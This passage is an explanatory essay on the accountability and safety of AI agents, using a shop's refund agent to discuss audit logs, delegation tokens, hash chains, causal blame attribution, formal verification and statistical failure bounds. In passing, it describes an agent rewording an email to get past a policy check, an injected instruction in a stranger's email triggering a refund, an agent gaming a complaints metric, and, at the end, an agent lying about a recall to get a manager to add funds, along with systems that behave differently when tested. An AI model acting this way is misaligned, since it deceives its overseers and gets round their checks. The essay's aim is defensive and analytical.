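Freezing the agent's memory, skills and model would avoid these problems, but a frozen agent would keep sending "6,000" to refund a £60 kettle after the payment company had switched from pence to pounds. It would also keep quoting last year's returns policy. The £2,000 limit on the refund account would stop the £6,000 payment, but not a £20 refund that had become £2,000.

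Having people update a frozen agent seems to work for payment rules, but only if somebody notices the change, and the agent can't be relied on to do so. *BlindToChange* (2026) argues that telling an agent to verify everything eventually takes too many resources, and that an agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of. It recommends also keeping the model's built-in knowledge up to date. That requires changing the weights, after which the shop has to repeat its tests.

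A reasonable compromise is to match the level of review to what an update can do. The agent could store dated facts by itself, such as "scans are two days late this week". A new procedure would need a replay and a person's approval, and only people could change the payment rules. Barke and Murali suggest using repeated failures to propose missing rules, which people then review. If the monitor blocks twenty refunds in a week because scans are late, the shop learns that its rule needs a provision for late scans, and the agent doesn't have to invent one.

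## Can an action be traced to those responsible for it?

Some refunds will go wrong, however carefully the shop reviews its rules. Suppose a customer's kettle arrives with a broken lid and she asks for £10 back. The support agent hands the job to a payment agent, which calls the payment tool, and the tool pays her £60. The shop wants to know what happened, under whose authority, whether it was permitted, what caused it and who must answer for the extra £50.

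An ordinary log might record "payment executed, £60, order 4821". *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that logs typically capture such events without linking them to what the user wanted, who approved the action or how one agent passed the task to another.

### What each step must record

To answer the other questions, the shop needs a record from every step:

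| Step | What its record must hold |
|---|---|
| Customer | Her login and her request: "£10 back for the lid" |
| Support agent | Its identity, the message it acted on, the authority the shop gave it, and the agent it handed the job to |
| Payment agent | Its identity, the task it was given ("refund £10 on order 4821"), the limits on its authority, the checks it ran, and its request ("pay £60") |
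| Payment tool | The request it received, the credential that came with it, and the amount it paid |

These records show that the payment agent turned £10 into £60. If the payment agent's record had omitted the task it was given, the shop would know only that the customer asked for £10 and the tool paid £60. It couldn't tell whether the support agent passed on the wrong amount or the payment agent changed it, so it wouldn't know which agent to repair. It is safer for both agents to record the task, so that an investigator can compare the two versions.

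The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't find out whose agent was at fault, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

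*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that checks a log against a rule and returns "complies", "violates" or "undecidable". The paper proves that the answer is "undecidable" if the rule needs a field that none of the relevant entries contain, however many events the log holds. For example, if staff must approve refunds above £50 but the log has no field for approvals, the record of a £60 refund looks the same whether or not somebody approved it.

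The record should also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. A log of successful actions would show only the approved email, so an auditor would have no reason to ask whether the agent had reworded it to get around the check.

### Whose authority the agent used

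If the agent logs in as Priya, every later log records its actions under her name. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) explains an alternative based on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one program access to another without sharing a password. Since 2020, an OAuth extension called token exchange has let a single token (a digital pass) identify both the person who delegated a task and the agent acting for her. The payment log could then show "support agent, acting for Priya". Darinor says that most agent systems still don't do this and that nobody yet enforces the delegation chain.

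A log also has to identify which running copy of an agent acted. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. If the shop runs 50 copies of its support agent and one has learned a bad rule, nobody could tell which one from a log that names only the software. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a draft written partly by Anthropic and OpenAI staff, proposes that the platform running an agent give it an identifier and vouch for it with a digital signature. The identifier is never reused, so an old log entry can't point to an agent that started months later. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so the shop would still need something like token exchange to show whom the agent was acting for.

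A token could also permit only one refund of up to £10 on order 4821 and expire after ten minutes. It would have stopped the £60 payment, and it makes tracing easier because few agents could have held a valid token for that order at that moment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends permissions of this kind for high-stakes work. It also proposes that if an agent's behaviour looks suspicious, its tokens should be cancelled immediately along the whole chain.

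An agent can act on an instruction from the wrong person even when every permission is valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore separates a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where each piece of content came from. If a line hidden in a stranger's email makes a shop's support agent issue a refund, the delegation graph shows a valid path from the shop to the agent to the payment tool. Only the provenance graph shows that the instruction came from the email.

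### A chain of three entries

These records can't be trusted if the person at fault can edit them. Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection from level 0 (none) to level 3. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash function H turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. (The codes below are invented; those of SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.)

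| Entry | Text | Stored code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent to payment agent: refund £10 on order 4821 | H(text 1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | Payment agent to payment tool: pay £60 | H(text 2, 7c1e) = b204 |
| 3 | Payment tool: £60 paid | H(text 3, b204) = 39fa |

Suppose the payment agent's maker changes "£10" in entry 1 to "£60" to shift the blame. An auditor who recalculates the first code gets, say, e58d instead of 7c1e. If the maker replaces the stored code as well, the second code no longer matches, because H(text 2, e58d) isn't b204. If the maker replaces the second code too, the third no longer matches. To hide the change, the maker has to recalculate every code, and the chain will then no longer end in 39fa.

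Anyone who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate the chain, so somebody else, such as the bank, should keep a copy of 39fa. The copy would also reveal if someone cut off entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries. Signatures also help, because if the support agent signs entry 1 with its own secret key, the payment agent's maker can't sign the altered version. But a shop that holds all the keys could rewrite the log and sign it again, so an outside copy is still useful.

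A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it, or reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the payment agent had made a second payment by a route that bypassed the log, the three entries would still pass every check. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) tries to address responsibility earlier, with a programming language in which each agent's mandate, authority, permitted effects and evidence are declared together. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee complete or tamper-proof records.

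### Separate records and the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own behaviour, using a shared identifier to link the records. Comparing them could then reveal discrepancies, such as a bank recording two payments where the agent recorded one. They also want the records stored separately from the agent, because an agent's own account isn't proof to a sceptical third party. An independent log could issue receipts so that nobody can later deny that a record existed.

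They wrote this architecture as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but the IETF hasn't adopted this individual proposal. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on the subject in May, and the IETF declined in July. The session still took place at the November meeting in San Francisco, as a preliminary discussion and not a working group meeting. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, use cases and a draft charter, and it excluded presentations of solutions. Meanwhile, the group that maintains OAuth has been asking whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold for agents, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. A shop that wants traceable refunds this year will have to proceed without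 a finished standard.

The shared identifier that makes tracing possible also threatens privacy. In her article on identifying agents, Flanagan imagines a traveler who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of this, but someone could piece it together from linked records. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and hashed summaries, but haven't established which methods would keep enough detail for an audit. The shop could keep the customer's message and share only a hash of it. It should add a random number before hashing, or anyone could identify a short message by trying likely ones.

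### How auditable are agents now?

Nian and colleagues turn an auditor's questions into measures:

| Question | Main measures |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields for each |
| In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, including retries and approvals |
| Can one decide whether it complied? | Share of rules the record can settle |
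| Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
| Can one trust the evidence? | Protection level, from 0 to 3 |

A log that records every payment but none of the tasks that led to them would score 100% for payment coverage and 0% for complete chains. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on every main measure, but they do not yet have a method for choosing those thresholds.

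Nian and colleagues draw their evidence from three studies. In the first, a program scanned six open-source agent projects and flagged 617 security problems, 44% of them critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan provides little direct evidence about audit records, and Nian and colleagues treat it only as indirect evidence that the projects would fail an audit's stricter demands.

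The second study is more useful to the shop. A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation. Its record would therefore show that the payment agent requested £60 but might not show that the support agent had asked for £10.

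The third study tried to identify the responsible agent when the log is missing. Each agent's text carried a faint statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key could detect. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. Without any agent identifiers, its accuracy at identifying agents was only 22% to 24%. Rival methods reached at most about 4%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the method is no substitute for keeping a log.

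Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of one working system.

### What caused the loss?

Even a complete record doesn't establish what caused the loss. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signed records with a test of causation. Their system, AUDITA, is designed for fleets of robots but can analyse any group of agents whose messages it records. Each message includes its author, content, intended effect and signature, along with the earlier messages it acts on. After an incident, AUDITA discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome and tests what would have happened without the others.

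Removing one message at a time isn't enough. Suppose the payment tool pays if either the warehouse agent or the courier's agent reports a return, and both wrongly report one. Without either report, the tool would still have paid because of the other, so each agent's owner could argue that its report made no difference. AUDITA instead looks for a minimal set of messages, X, whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding a set W of other facts fixed. Each message in X then gets the grade

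ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets. Here X contains both reports and W is empty, so each agent gets ½. If the tool had needed both reports, removing either one would have stopped the payment, and each agent would get 1. The grades therefore measure involvement and don't divide up a bill. Before AUDITA reports a cause, it reruns the incident without it to confirm the effect.

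AUDITA finds an agent culpable only if the agent was involved and broke a duty written down beforehand, such as "report a return only after a scan". It checks for a breach using the agent's own signed messages and the inputs the agent acted on. Du and Chen prove that AUDITA never finds an agent culpable if the agent kept its duties, whatever the other agents do. This holds because a finding requires a breach in the agent's own signed conduct, and nobody else can sign for it.

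This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but one kind of attack shows why it helps to separate involvement from culpability. A malicious insider can program an agent to do harm whenever an innocent agent sends a routine message. The message is then a cause of the harm, which wouldn't have happened without it. Du and Chen staged such attacks in 600 incidents. The innocent agent's involvement rose to 1 every time, but AUDITA never found that agent culpable, and it always identified the attacker.

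The theorem assumes that the agents can be rerun exactly, that they influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. A shop that uses a model over the internet usually can't rerun it exactly, so it would get only statistical evidence of causes. The verdicts also depend on the standard of duty. When Du and Chen changed only that standard, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that if an agent can meet its duties and still make a mistake, no test of this kind can both clear every agent that met its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

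In one test, groups of models solved school maths problems, and Du and Chen compared each method's grades with reference grades. AUDITA's average error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival and 0.589 for a language model judge. AUDITA had an advantage because the reference grades came from the same theory of cause and duty that it uses. It made no errors on simulated robot accidents based on public accident reports.

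The results on innocent parties are more persuasive. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, AUDITA never identified one, while language models named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". Forged entries didn't change AUDITA's verdict, but the same forgeries in an unsigned copy of the record got an innocent party blamed in all 450 attempts. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, AUDITA missed some of the responsibility but didn't implicate anyone wrongly.

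An organization with only ordinary logs would get little of this benefit. On 184 logs of incidents that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of AUDITA identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models.

### Can responsibility be computed?

Causing a loss, deserving blame for it and owing money for it are different things. The courier's agent may have helped cause the refund without breaking any duty. A clerk who approves refunds without reading them is careless even if the payments are correct. The law may also require the shop to bear a loss when none of its staff did anything wrong. Du and Chen offer AUDITA's verdicts as evidence for courts and insurers, and say that dividing liability also requires legal doctrine and discretion.

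Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to compute more of the answer. They define the causal contribution of a party p, such as a company, to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ without p's decisions]

Suppose the agent overpays in 20% of lid cases when it uses a supplier's badly written refund skill, but in only 5% when it uses a neutral one. The supplier's contribution is 0.15. Hu and colleagues count a contribution only if the party could have foreseen the harm, judged by what a reasonably informed company in its position should have anticipated. A supplier therefore can't escape responsibility by failing to test its skill. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or certification.

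A three-way table, called a "responsibility tensor", then records each party's responsibility for each harm under headings such as law, standards and professional practice. A weighted average over the headings gives each party's overall share.

The formula for κ fails for the two false reports. Removing either report leaves the probability of payment unchanged, so both contributions are zero and institutions get all the responsibility, while AUDITA would give each agent ½. The formula also makes shares proportional to contributions but doesn't specify how much responsibility to leave for institutions.

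Assigning responsibility for an agent's failures still takes human judgement, as a worked example from Hu and colleagues shows. They trained a monitor on the runs of a web-browsing agent, and it linked later failure to badly aimed searches and to detours to an outside search engine. They hold the developer of the search skill responsible for the bad searches, for not setting limits, and the platform's operator responsible for the detours, for not blocking them. But the monitor shows only that runs with these patterns often fail. People decided who should have prevented the patterns, and the example does not quantify each party's share of responsibility.

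Hu and colleagues expect companies to dispute the weights, and argue that writing them down at least makes the disagreement explicit. This is fair, but a figure such as "37% responsible" could still look more objective than the choices behind it. They also answer the objection that extra recording favours rich companies and slows useful products. They argue that adoption depends more on trust than on the cost of keeping records.

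### Accept liability or ask again

As a chain of agents grows longer, more parties share responsibility, and each can blame the next. Companies often respond by having a person approve the result, but an approver who gets too many requests tires and stops checking. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where people without real control are there only to absorb liability. They suggest demanding more attention from approvers in uncertain or critical cases and interrupting them less in routine ones. The record of an approval should also include what the approver saw, so that an investigator can judge whether the approver could have noticed the mistake.

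Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At points set in advance by contract, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person who started the task for new authority. Suppose the payment agent belongs to a payment company and is about to pass the refund to a bank's agent. If the payment company accepted liability, it would repay the shop for any mistake by the bank's agent and then try to recover the money from the bank. Otherwise, the payment agent would stop until the shop approved the handover.

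Since software has no money, a company has to guarantee an agent's promise, and a small supplier might be unable to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest elsewhere that those who take on a task first put down a deposit, which they lose if they fail. Stopping often to request authority would also bring back the problem of tired approvers. The shop could let the payment company accept liability for refunds up to £100 and require its agent to ask a manager about anything larger. Nobody has yet tested firebreaks in a working market of agents.

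## How far can formal guarantees about agents reach?

Records and contracts help settle who pays after a loss, but the shop would rather prevent it. Researchers disagree about how much a guarantee could rule out in advance. Some want proofs about an agent's effects on the world, and others would prove properties only of the software that carries out its actions. A third group measures how often an agent fails and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate.

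### Proofs about the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They doubt that testing alone can show this. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, they point out, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts:

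- A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the agent meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The shop could then specify outcomes, such as "every customer who returns a kettle gets her money back". The world model would have to cover the courier, the warehouse, the bank and the customer, whereas the framework proof covered only what the payment software sends out.

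Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part. The weaker world models include simulators that a neural network has learned and nobody can inspect. Stronger ones are causal models that experts have fully audited, or models verified against the laws of physics. Because people are hard to predict, they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. For example, a customer might return the kettle, keep it or send back a different item, and the shop's rule would have to hold in all three cases.

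The British research funding agency ARIA backs Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with £59 million. The programme's 2024 plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

The programme is now narrower. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities. In her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs, and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency won't go ahead with a planned second round of projects on physical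 systems. It is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA's new projects mostly concern proofs about software and hardware, which is closer to what the second group of researchers wants, though ARIA still wants its tools to handle models of power grids and supply chains eventually. It attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to international politics, so the change isn't evidence that good world models are impossible.

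### Proofs about the software

Moon and Varshney would prove only that the framework never lets a forbidden event through, whatever the model requests. They argue that an agent cannot succeed at an action it cannot issue. They compare this guarantee to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when the operators lose control, and to a valve that opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure.

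Verifying the code through which an agent acts gives a narrower guarantee, but one that doesn't require trusting the model. The proof doesn't have to describe how customers or couriers behave, but it holds only if every outside effect passes through the verified code. A further goal is a theorem that combines this guarantee with statistical guarantees about what a model writes.

### Limits on how often an agent fails

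Suppose the shop picks 1,000 refund requests at random from those its agent will face, runs the agent on each and finds no wrongful refund. If the true rate of wrongful refunds is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to harmful text, uses this to find the highest plausible rate. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is the rate at which a clean record would have a 2.5% chance:

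(1 − p)^1000 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0037

The interval therefore runs from 0 to 0.37%. If the shop wants only an upper limit, it can put the whole 5% chance of error at that end and get 0.30%. With one wrongful refund in the test, the interval would have run from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The 95% means that if many shops tested their agents this way, at most about one in twenty would get an interval that missed the true rate.

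A limit of 0.37% still allows about 370 wrongful refunds in every 100,000 runs. To lower the limit to one in a million, the shop would need about 3.7 million runs without a wrongful refund.

Nazeri and colleagues point out that the lower bound on the failure rate stays at zero until somebody observes a failure, although a language model's true rate is rarely zero. Their method searches for harmful answers that a model could give to one fixed prompt and adds up their probabilities. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this sum. The method can therefore prove that a model is too dangerous for some use, but not that it is safe enough.

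*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that the steps of an agent's run are not independent, because each depends on the earlier ones, and that developers have to estimate the rates again when the model changes. The shop can avoid the first problem by counting whole runs instead of steps, but it still has to retest after each model change.

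### What forty failures show

Developers also test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task that has several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test of this kind from 2024. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each had ten tries at each of four stages, always starting from a position the testers had prepared, and each failed all forty. The paper calculates, at a confidence level of 97.5%, how many tries such a model could have in the real world before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%.

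How far formal guarantees about agents can reach depends on what the model loses when it fails. Let p be its chance of success at each stage and B the number of tries, each at a single stage.

| After a failure | Chance of finishing, for small p | Tries covered |
|---|---|---|
| The model starts the whole task again | About B × p⁴ | 169 |
| The model keeps the stages it has passed | About (B × p)⁴ / 24 | 10 |

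Forty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate p of up to 8.8% per attempt, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. A model that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row, which is rare at that rate, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. An agent that saves its work is closer to the second row of the table, so the same forty failures support far less confidence in it. The budgets in the last column come from stricter calculations than the approximations beside them.

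Both budgets also assume that the model's chance of success in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption. An agent that learns from its failures or finds a route around a stage would break it.

### Combining measurement with a filter

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, apply statistics to an agent's surroundings instead of its model. They reduce each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the agent is inside a protected folder", and use a filter that permits only certain calls in each situation. They then calculate a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome, assuming that the model makes the worst choices the filter permits and that each call has the worst outcome probabilities consistent with past logs. The limit therefore still holds if the agent is switched to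 another model. In tests with seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight models, the filter prevented every unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes.

This caution requires a lot of data. Suppose the shop has ten combinations of situation and call, each with one safe and one harmful outcome, and 1,000 logged examples of each combination, all safe. At 95% confidence, Baheri and Wei's formula still allows for a 5.5% chance of harm per call. Reducing that to 1% would take about 30,000 examples of each combination. The method also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant and that the surroundings keep responding in the same way. A fraudster who changes tactics after each refusal would violate the second assumption.

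*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) covers monitors that rely on uncertain judgements. In one example, a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being sensitive and another a 25% chance, and the agent is about to send out text based on both. A monitor that checks each message separately against a 50% threshold would let this through. But the chance that at least one message is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't. The paper's monitor calculates an upper limit on this combined chance that holds however the errors are related, and compares that limit with the threshold.

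Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the same kind of interval as in the refund example to estimate how often such tools fail. They assume that attackers can't influence those failures. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier that reads only the shop's own files, but doubtful for one that reads email from strangers.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a related objection to relying on world models. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, so "you haven't actually solved the problem,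 you've just moved it around". The speaker would rather spend that effort listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step of a task has an independent error probability of ε = 0.1%, the chance of completing the task without an error is about 98% over 20 steps, but only 37% over 1,000. Proponents of guarantees based on world models argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably.

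The point about explicit assumptions is good, but the formula is less helpful because someone has to establish ε by measurement, with all the limits described above. An agent that searches for the plan its world model rates highest may also favour plans that the model rates too highly, so an average error rate could understate the error in the plans it chooses. The argument from dangerous plans is also insufficient, because an attacker needs accurate predictions about only one route, while a guarantee needs them about every route.

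In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that the known laws of physics already cover everyday life. Other commenters then argue whether anyone could work out from those laws how water freezes without having seen it. This dispute matters little for most agents. A shop's uncertainty about refunds, for example, comes mainly from people.

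Omohundro's other reply is stronger. Engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. That works for things people build, such as payment software and door locks, but not for a shop's customers, whose behavior the shop can't design.

In DNA synthesis, whether a guarantee is feasible depends on what has to be proved. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticises a proposal that synthesis machines should prove the DNA they make is safe for humans, which would take biological knowledge that nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more modest goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This needs a list of pathogens and a way to recognise them, but not a model of the human body. However, it gives no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list.

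### Can anyone define harm completely?

A commenter under Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends only ordinary requests, which happen to trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. Proving that the program never causes such harm would require a specification of every way its actions could damage any other system on the internet. Proving that a program behaves as its owner wants is much easier than proving that it harms nobody else.

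Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and warn that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. If the shop's rule were "keep complaints below ten a month", the agent could comply by making the complaints form hard to find. They suggest using several specifications at once, or cautious ones that forbid more than necessary. AI could also help draft and criticise specifications.

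They add that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. This is true, but a mistake in the objective matters more when people treat the result as guaranteed. Ammann also sees a problem in how specifications set acceptable levels of risk, and wants the people who bear those risks to have a say. At the shop, this would mean asking customers as well as managers how many wrongly refused refunds are too many.

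Proofs about software avoid much of the difficulty of defining harm by leaving harm out of the specification. The rule "No more than £2,000 leaves this account" is precise and prevents a good deal of harm without defining it. Statistical testing needs only a verdict on each run. A clerk can usually recognise a wrongful refund without a general theory of harm, but the results will leave out any harm that testers don't notice.

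### Does proof still cost too much?

Proofs about software used to take rare specialists years of work. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) describes the shortage of these specialists as an obstacle and suggests that AI could soon make up for it.

Language models have already written the proofs for Moon and Varshney's small framework. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people needn't trust the AI that writes a proof, or even understand the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking.

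The other obstacle has been size, because the effort of proof has grown steeply as systems get larger. Even so, Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which verified components withstood long simulated attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's cybersecurity projects are meant to test whether AI can make such proofs practical for the software and hardware that people use.

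Even when a proof is easy to produce, somebody has to decide what to prove. In mathematics this is often simple. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line as the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The shop has no equally precise statement of "treat customers fairly", and a faster prover won't correct a rule that the shop has written wrongly. Moon and Varshney's system, for example, has produced a valid proof about an empty list.

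A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so making proof easier doesn't supply a correct world model either. If a proof assumes that the courier scans every parcel within two days, the shop can check this only by watching the courier. Ammann expects that, as proof becomes easier, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully.

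Proofs that are easy to produce can help people find mistakes, because a failed proof attempt may reveal an assumption that nobody had written down. But if everyone overlooked the same case when writing a rule, a correct proof of that rule won't reveal it.

### An email that passes every check

The shop's refund account holds £2,000, and only a manager can add to it. The agent can email staff, but verified code prevents it from spending more than the balance. One morning the agent writes to the manager: "Forty customers have returned recalled kettles. Please add £5,000 today." There has been no recall, but the manager believes the message and transfers the money.

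The proof about the software still holds. The recipient was on the permitted list, the message contained no customer data, and the agent never touched the manager's account. But the shop can now lose £5,000 more than it planned for. The manager has a power that the agent lacks, and the agent got the benefit of that power by giving her a false belief.

Guaranteed safe AI could cover this case in principle, because its specification can refer to the shop's total losses. The world model would have to include the manager. If the model allows for anything she might do, the verifier will report that it can't guarantee the £2,000 limit. That warning is useful, but proving that the agent's emails never mislead her would require a model of what she knows and how she reads them.

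Statistical testing could at least estimate how often the agent sends deceptive emails. If staff checked 1,000 randomly chosen emails against the shop's records and found them all honest, the shop would get the same 0.37% limit as before. This works only if the staff can recognise a deceptive email and the agent writes the same way when nobody is checking.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. This is mainly a problem for the statistical position, because the failure rate in tests would then be a poor guide to the failure rate in real use. The proof about payments doesn't depend on reading the model's intentions, but it doesn't cover whether an email is true. The shop could make the deception less likely to succeed by having the top-up screen show the number of returns recorded in the warehouse database, which the agent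 can't edit.
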